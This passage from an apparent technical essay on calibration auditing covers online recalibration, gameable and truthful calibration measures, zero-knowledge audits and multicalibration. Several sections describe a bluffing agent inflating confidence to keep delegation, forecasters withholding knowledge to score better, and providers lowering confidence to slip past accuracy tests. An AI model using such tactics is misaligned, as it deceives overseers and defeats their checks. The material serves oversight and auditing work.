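and a dry day also gives zero. The sum of the squared errors therefore grows by at most 1 a day on average. After $T$ days, the errors add up to at most $\sqrt{mT}$ days on average, and allowing for the width of the intervals gives

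$$\text{average calibration error} \le \frac{1}{2m} + \sqrt{\frac{m}{T}}.$$

With ten intervals and 1,000 days, the bound is 0.15. With a hundred intervals and a million days, it is 0.015. The best choice of $m$ is about $T^{1/3}$, which makes the total error grow no faster than $T^{2/3}$, the rate in Foster and Vohra's original result. After more than two decades, Dai and Fishelson lowered the exponent from 2/3 to about 0.663. This improvement is small and matters more to theorists than to overseers.

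The forecaster in this game achieves low calibration error without looking at current weather conditions, so low error over a long record is no evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the individual events.

Foster and Hart conclude in *Calibeating* that experts should be judged by the Brier score instead. It is the sum of a calibration score, here the average squared gap between forecast and observed frequency, and a refinement score, which is low when occasions given the same forecast mostly turn out the same way. Suppose dry and rainy days alternate. A forecaster who always gives a 0.5 chance of rain has a calibration score of 0 and a refinement score of 0.25. A forecaster who gives 0.1 before each dry day and 0.9 before each rainy one has a calibration score of 0.01 and a refinement score of 0. The first forecaster does better on the calibration test, though the second has found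 the pattern and needs only a small correction.

### Recalibrating while the model is in use

An overseer who sees outcomes can turn the same result to good use. Kuleshov and Ermon (2016), in *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary*, place a calibrated forecaster of this kind behind any existing model:

1. Divide the model's raw confidences into intervals, and start a separate online forecaster for each.
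2. When the model gives an answer, find the interval that contains its raw confidence.
3. Show the overseer the forecast from that interval's forecaster instead of the raw confidence.
4. When the outcome arrives, pass it to that forecaster.

The recalibrated scores become calibrated whatever the model or the world does, and in the long run they are almost as accurate as the raw ones. The second guarantee holds only if accuracy is measured with a proper scoring rule. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper rule. If it rains every third day, always forecasting 0 scores better on that measure than the calibrated forecast of 1/3, so recalibration would appear to reduce accuracy.

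In one experiment, Kuleshov and Ermon used a model that output 0.3 before every 0 and 0.7 before every 1. A plain online forecaster became calibrated after about 300 outcomes by always predicting 0.5. The recalibrated model also became calibrated, and its predictions became perfect, because the raw scores already separated the two outcomes. When they replaced the model with noise and chose the outcomes to contradict the forecasts, the recalibration method was still calibrated but not very accurate. On genetic predictions of diabetes for 3,443 people, the method corrected the raw scores almost completely, and the loss in accuracy shrank to within 0.01.

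Updating the calibration map online, as outcomes come in, is the best answer so far to a model whose behaviour changes after the fit. In the Confidence Game, a map fitted at one rate of bluffing still showed 0.60 after the agent's success rate had dropped to 52%. An online map would move towards 0.52 as the failures came in, but it still wouldn't separate bluffs from honest high reports. Once the score falls below 0.60, the user stops delegating, so the map gets no more outcomes unless she pays for some tasks as tests.

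The guarantee also requires many outcomes. If ten intervals receive equal traffic, each forecaster gets a tenth of the outcomes, so reaching the bound of 0.15 takes about 10,000 outcomes instead of 1,000. Like adaptive conformal prediction, the method controls only a long-run average and needs the outcome of every answer. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) reduces the dependence on calibration by auditing some of the decisions to control errors. Its guarantee holds however bad the confidence scores are, and online recalibration only reduces the auditing needed. That seems the safer design, because a failure of calibration then adds auditing work without making the decisions less reliable.

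### Measures that a forecaster can't easily game

A forecaster can also look better calibrated by hiding some of what it knows. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with outcomes in blocks of three. The first outcome in each block is a fair coin flip, the second is always 0 and the third is always 1. An honest forecaster predicts 0.5, 0 and 1.

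Over 100 blocks, the number of heads typically differs from 50 by about four, so the honest forecaster has an ECE of about 0.013. A strategic forecaster can get an ECE of exactly zero by saying 0.5 before one of the certain outcomes in each block. If the coin gives 1, she says 0.5 again before the certain 0. If it gives 0, she honestly says 0 before the certain 0, then says 0.5 before the certain 1. Each block then contributes one success and one failure at 0.5. Because she withholds a certain prediction in every block, her Brier score is 0.167, compared with the honest forecaster's 0.083.

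The problem extends beyond contrived sequences. For a smoothed version of ECE, Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a strategic forecaster can score far better than an honest one on any long sequence of independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Proper scoring rules avoid this problem, but they measure more than calibration.

Their remedy is to flip a coin for each step, keep only the steps that come up heads, compute the smoothed error on those, and average over all possible flips. In the block example, the strategic forecaster can no longer rely on an outcome that is certain to be 0 to cancel one that happened to be 1, because often only one of the two stays in the sample. Under this measure, honest forecasting is optimal up to a constant factor.

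Hartline and colleagues' two-group measure makes honesty exactly optimal, but only in the batch setting, where a forecaster can't adjust later forecasts to earlier outcomes. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no measure can make honesty exactly optimal for forecasts made one after another if it also separates calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones. Suppose ten fair coin flips, each recorded as 0 or 1, are followed by ten certain 1s. About once in a thousand times, all ten flips give 0. An honest forecaster would then switch from 0.5 to 1, and her forecasts of 0.5 would all have been followed by 0s. If she stayed at 0.5 instead, those forecasts would be followed by ten 0s and ten 1s, and she would appear perfectly calibrated.

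Such histories become very rare as the sequence grows. Gokul and colleagues construct a measure that ignores errors small enough to be due to chance and adds a squared error with a small weight. Under this measure, the most a forecaster can gain from dishonesty shrinks almost exponentially with the length of the sequence. An auditor can therefore use a calibration measure that is practically safe from gaming, as long as the forecaster cares only about the measure, unlike the agent in the Confidence Game.

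### A provider who makes a model look unsure

A provider can gain from confidence that is too low, though inflated confidence is the usual worry. Suppose a lender's model passes uncertain applications to a slow manual review. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) point out that a dishonest lender could lower the model's confidence for people it doesn't want as customers. The lender never openly refuses them, and the model's predictions stay as accurate as before, so an accuracy test wouldn't detect the change.

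The researchers altered models in this way on five data sets. The targets included one kind of tree in a set of pictures, white men in a set of faces, and young applicants with low credit scores seeking home improvement loans. All the models had fitted temperatures before the alteration.

| Data | Share targeted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | Error at the affected confidence |
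|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | 5.3% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 0.033 | 0.091 | 0.37 |
| Pictures (CIFAR-100) | 1.0% | 84.0% | 83.9% | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.58 |
| Faces | 22.9% | 56.9% | 57.0% | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.33 |
| Loans | 2.2% | 91.7% | 91.8% | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.11 |
| Incomes | 8.4% | 85.0% | 84.9% | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.09 |

A calibration test can detect the alteration when an accuracy test can't, because the affected answers are right far more often than their confidence suggests. But the overall ECE is a less reliable sign of it than the table implies. Changing the confidence of 1% of the pictures can move ECE by at most about 0.02, yet it rose by 0.116 on CIFAR-100. Most of that rise must have come from other pictures, whose calibration the alteration apparently also damaged. If a provider changed the confidence of only that 1%, the alteration would be much harder to detect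 from the overall ECE, so the auditor should check calibration separately at each level of confidence.

The proposed audit does this without revealing the model. It relies on a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that a statement is true and discloses nothing else:

1. The auditor supplies labelled reference examples and sets a tolerance for the calibration error.
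2. The provider commits to one model, which fixes it without showing it.
3. The provider proves that the confidences on the reference examples come from that model.
4. The proof sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence.
5. The auditor learns only whether every bin is within the tolerance.

The provider can't falsify the calculation, but poor reference examples can still make the result unreliable. Detection became steadily less reliable as Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted group from the reference set. The auditor must therefore suspect the right groups or collect a sample broad enough to include them. The provider can supply the examples instead, which is cheaper, but then the auditor has to trust that they are representative.

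A failed audit is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove fraud, since a model may be miscalibrated by accident. Computing time is another obstacle. On a laptop, the proof took 0.42 seconds per example for the loan model and 333 seconds for the face model. At that rate, a thousand examples would take seven minutes for the loan model and almost four days for the face model, and the largest language models are far bigger than either.

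A model can also pass the audit because its errors cancel out. The audit pools all the reference examples with similar confidence. If the model is underconfident on one group and overconfident on another at the same confidence level, the pooled examples can look perfectly calibrated.

### Calibrated at 80% and wrong for both groups

Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.80 to 200 answers, half about contracts and half about tax. It is right on 95 of the 100 contract questions and 65 of the 100 tax questions. Overall it is right on 160 of 200, or 80%, so its ECE is zero.

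An overseer who accepts every answer scored above 0.75 expects 20 errors per hundred but gets 35 per hundred on tax. One who requires 0.90 checks all the contract answers, although 95% of them are right. Scoring contract answers at 0.95 and tax answers at 0.65 would fix both problems. It would also lower the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.1375 and raise the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.73, a gain that comes from knowing whether an answer is about contracts or tax.

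Errors of this kind occur in language models, and grouping answers by topic doesn't always reveal them. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) looked at answers about computer security whose confidence, after correction by topic, was between 0.7 and 0.8. When these answers were grouped by features of the model's written reasoning, the confidence was too high for some groups and too low for others.

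Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, call the remedy multicalibration. Choose a collection of groups, which may overlap. A predictor is multicalibrated to within $\alpha$ if, for every group $S$ and every stated probability $v$,

$$\bigl|\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{group } S,\ \text{confidence } v) - v\bigr| \le \alpha,$$

with an allowance for combinations too rare to measure. Their algorithm searches for a group and a confidence level where the gap is too large, shifts those predictions by the gap, and searches again. Fixing one group can upset another that overlaps with it, so the search may return to the same group. It must end, however, because each exact correction lowers the expected Brier score by the share of answers it affects times the squared gap. In the example, the two corrections lower it by $0.5 \times 0.15^2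 = 0.01125$ each, which accounts for the whole improvement.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration barely reduces accuracy. A provider can apply it to any finished model, so it is a fitted correction and depends on its labelled data as the others do. It also protects only groups that a rule can pick out from the available information. The false beliefs that a model repeats ten times out of ten also form a group, but nobody can correct them as a group without a way to recognize them.

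Multicalibration can require many more labels than ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes how many it needs in the worst case. For an error of $\varepsilon$, ordinary calibration takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels, while multicalibration takes about $1/\varepsilon^3$ if the number of groups can grow as the target error shrinks. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 400 labels for ordinary calibration and 8,000 for multicalibration. With a fixed number of groups, the rate remains $1/\varepsilon^2$, but the constant can be huge, since ten overlapping groups can divide the questions into as many as 1,024 combinations.

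To measure an accuracy near 80% to within five percentage points, an engineer needs about 250 labelled answers from one group at one confidence level. If the group is small, supplying 2% of the traffic, and a tenth of its answers have that confidence, getting 250 of them by random sampling means labelling about 125,000 answers. But the engineer knows each answer's group and confidence score before anyone labels it, and can select those 250 directly. An auditor with a limited budget should do the same for the groups where errors would matter most.

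### What to ask a provider for

An auditor who receives only a fitted score and a low ECE can check very little. A useful audit would need at least the following:

- **Raw scores with outcomes.** The auditor can then see how large the correction is, and compute the Brier score and AUROC as well as the calibration error. The outcomes should include answers that the overseer rejected.
- **The fitted map.** The auditor can then check the correction at every score and see where it merges different raw scores into one.
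- **The fitting data and their date.** The auditor needs to know the tasks, the number of labels, the share of right answers and who or what supplied the labels. The date shows whether the provider has retrained the model or changed its prompt since the fit.
- **Results by group.** Each result should come with the number of answers behind it. The auditor should choose the groups, preferably after the provider has committed to a model, so that the provider can't tune the model to pass on those groups alone.

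None of these checks requires access to internal activations, though that access would help an auditor find out why a score is wrong. A provider that wants to keep its raw scores secret could prove statements about them instead. The zero-knowledge audit could in principle check each group separately by using more bins. The public reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed contain no calibration results, so an outside auditor would have to request every item on this list.
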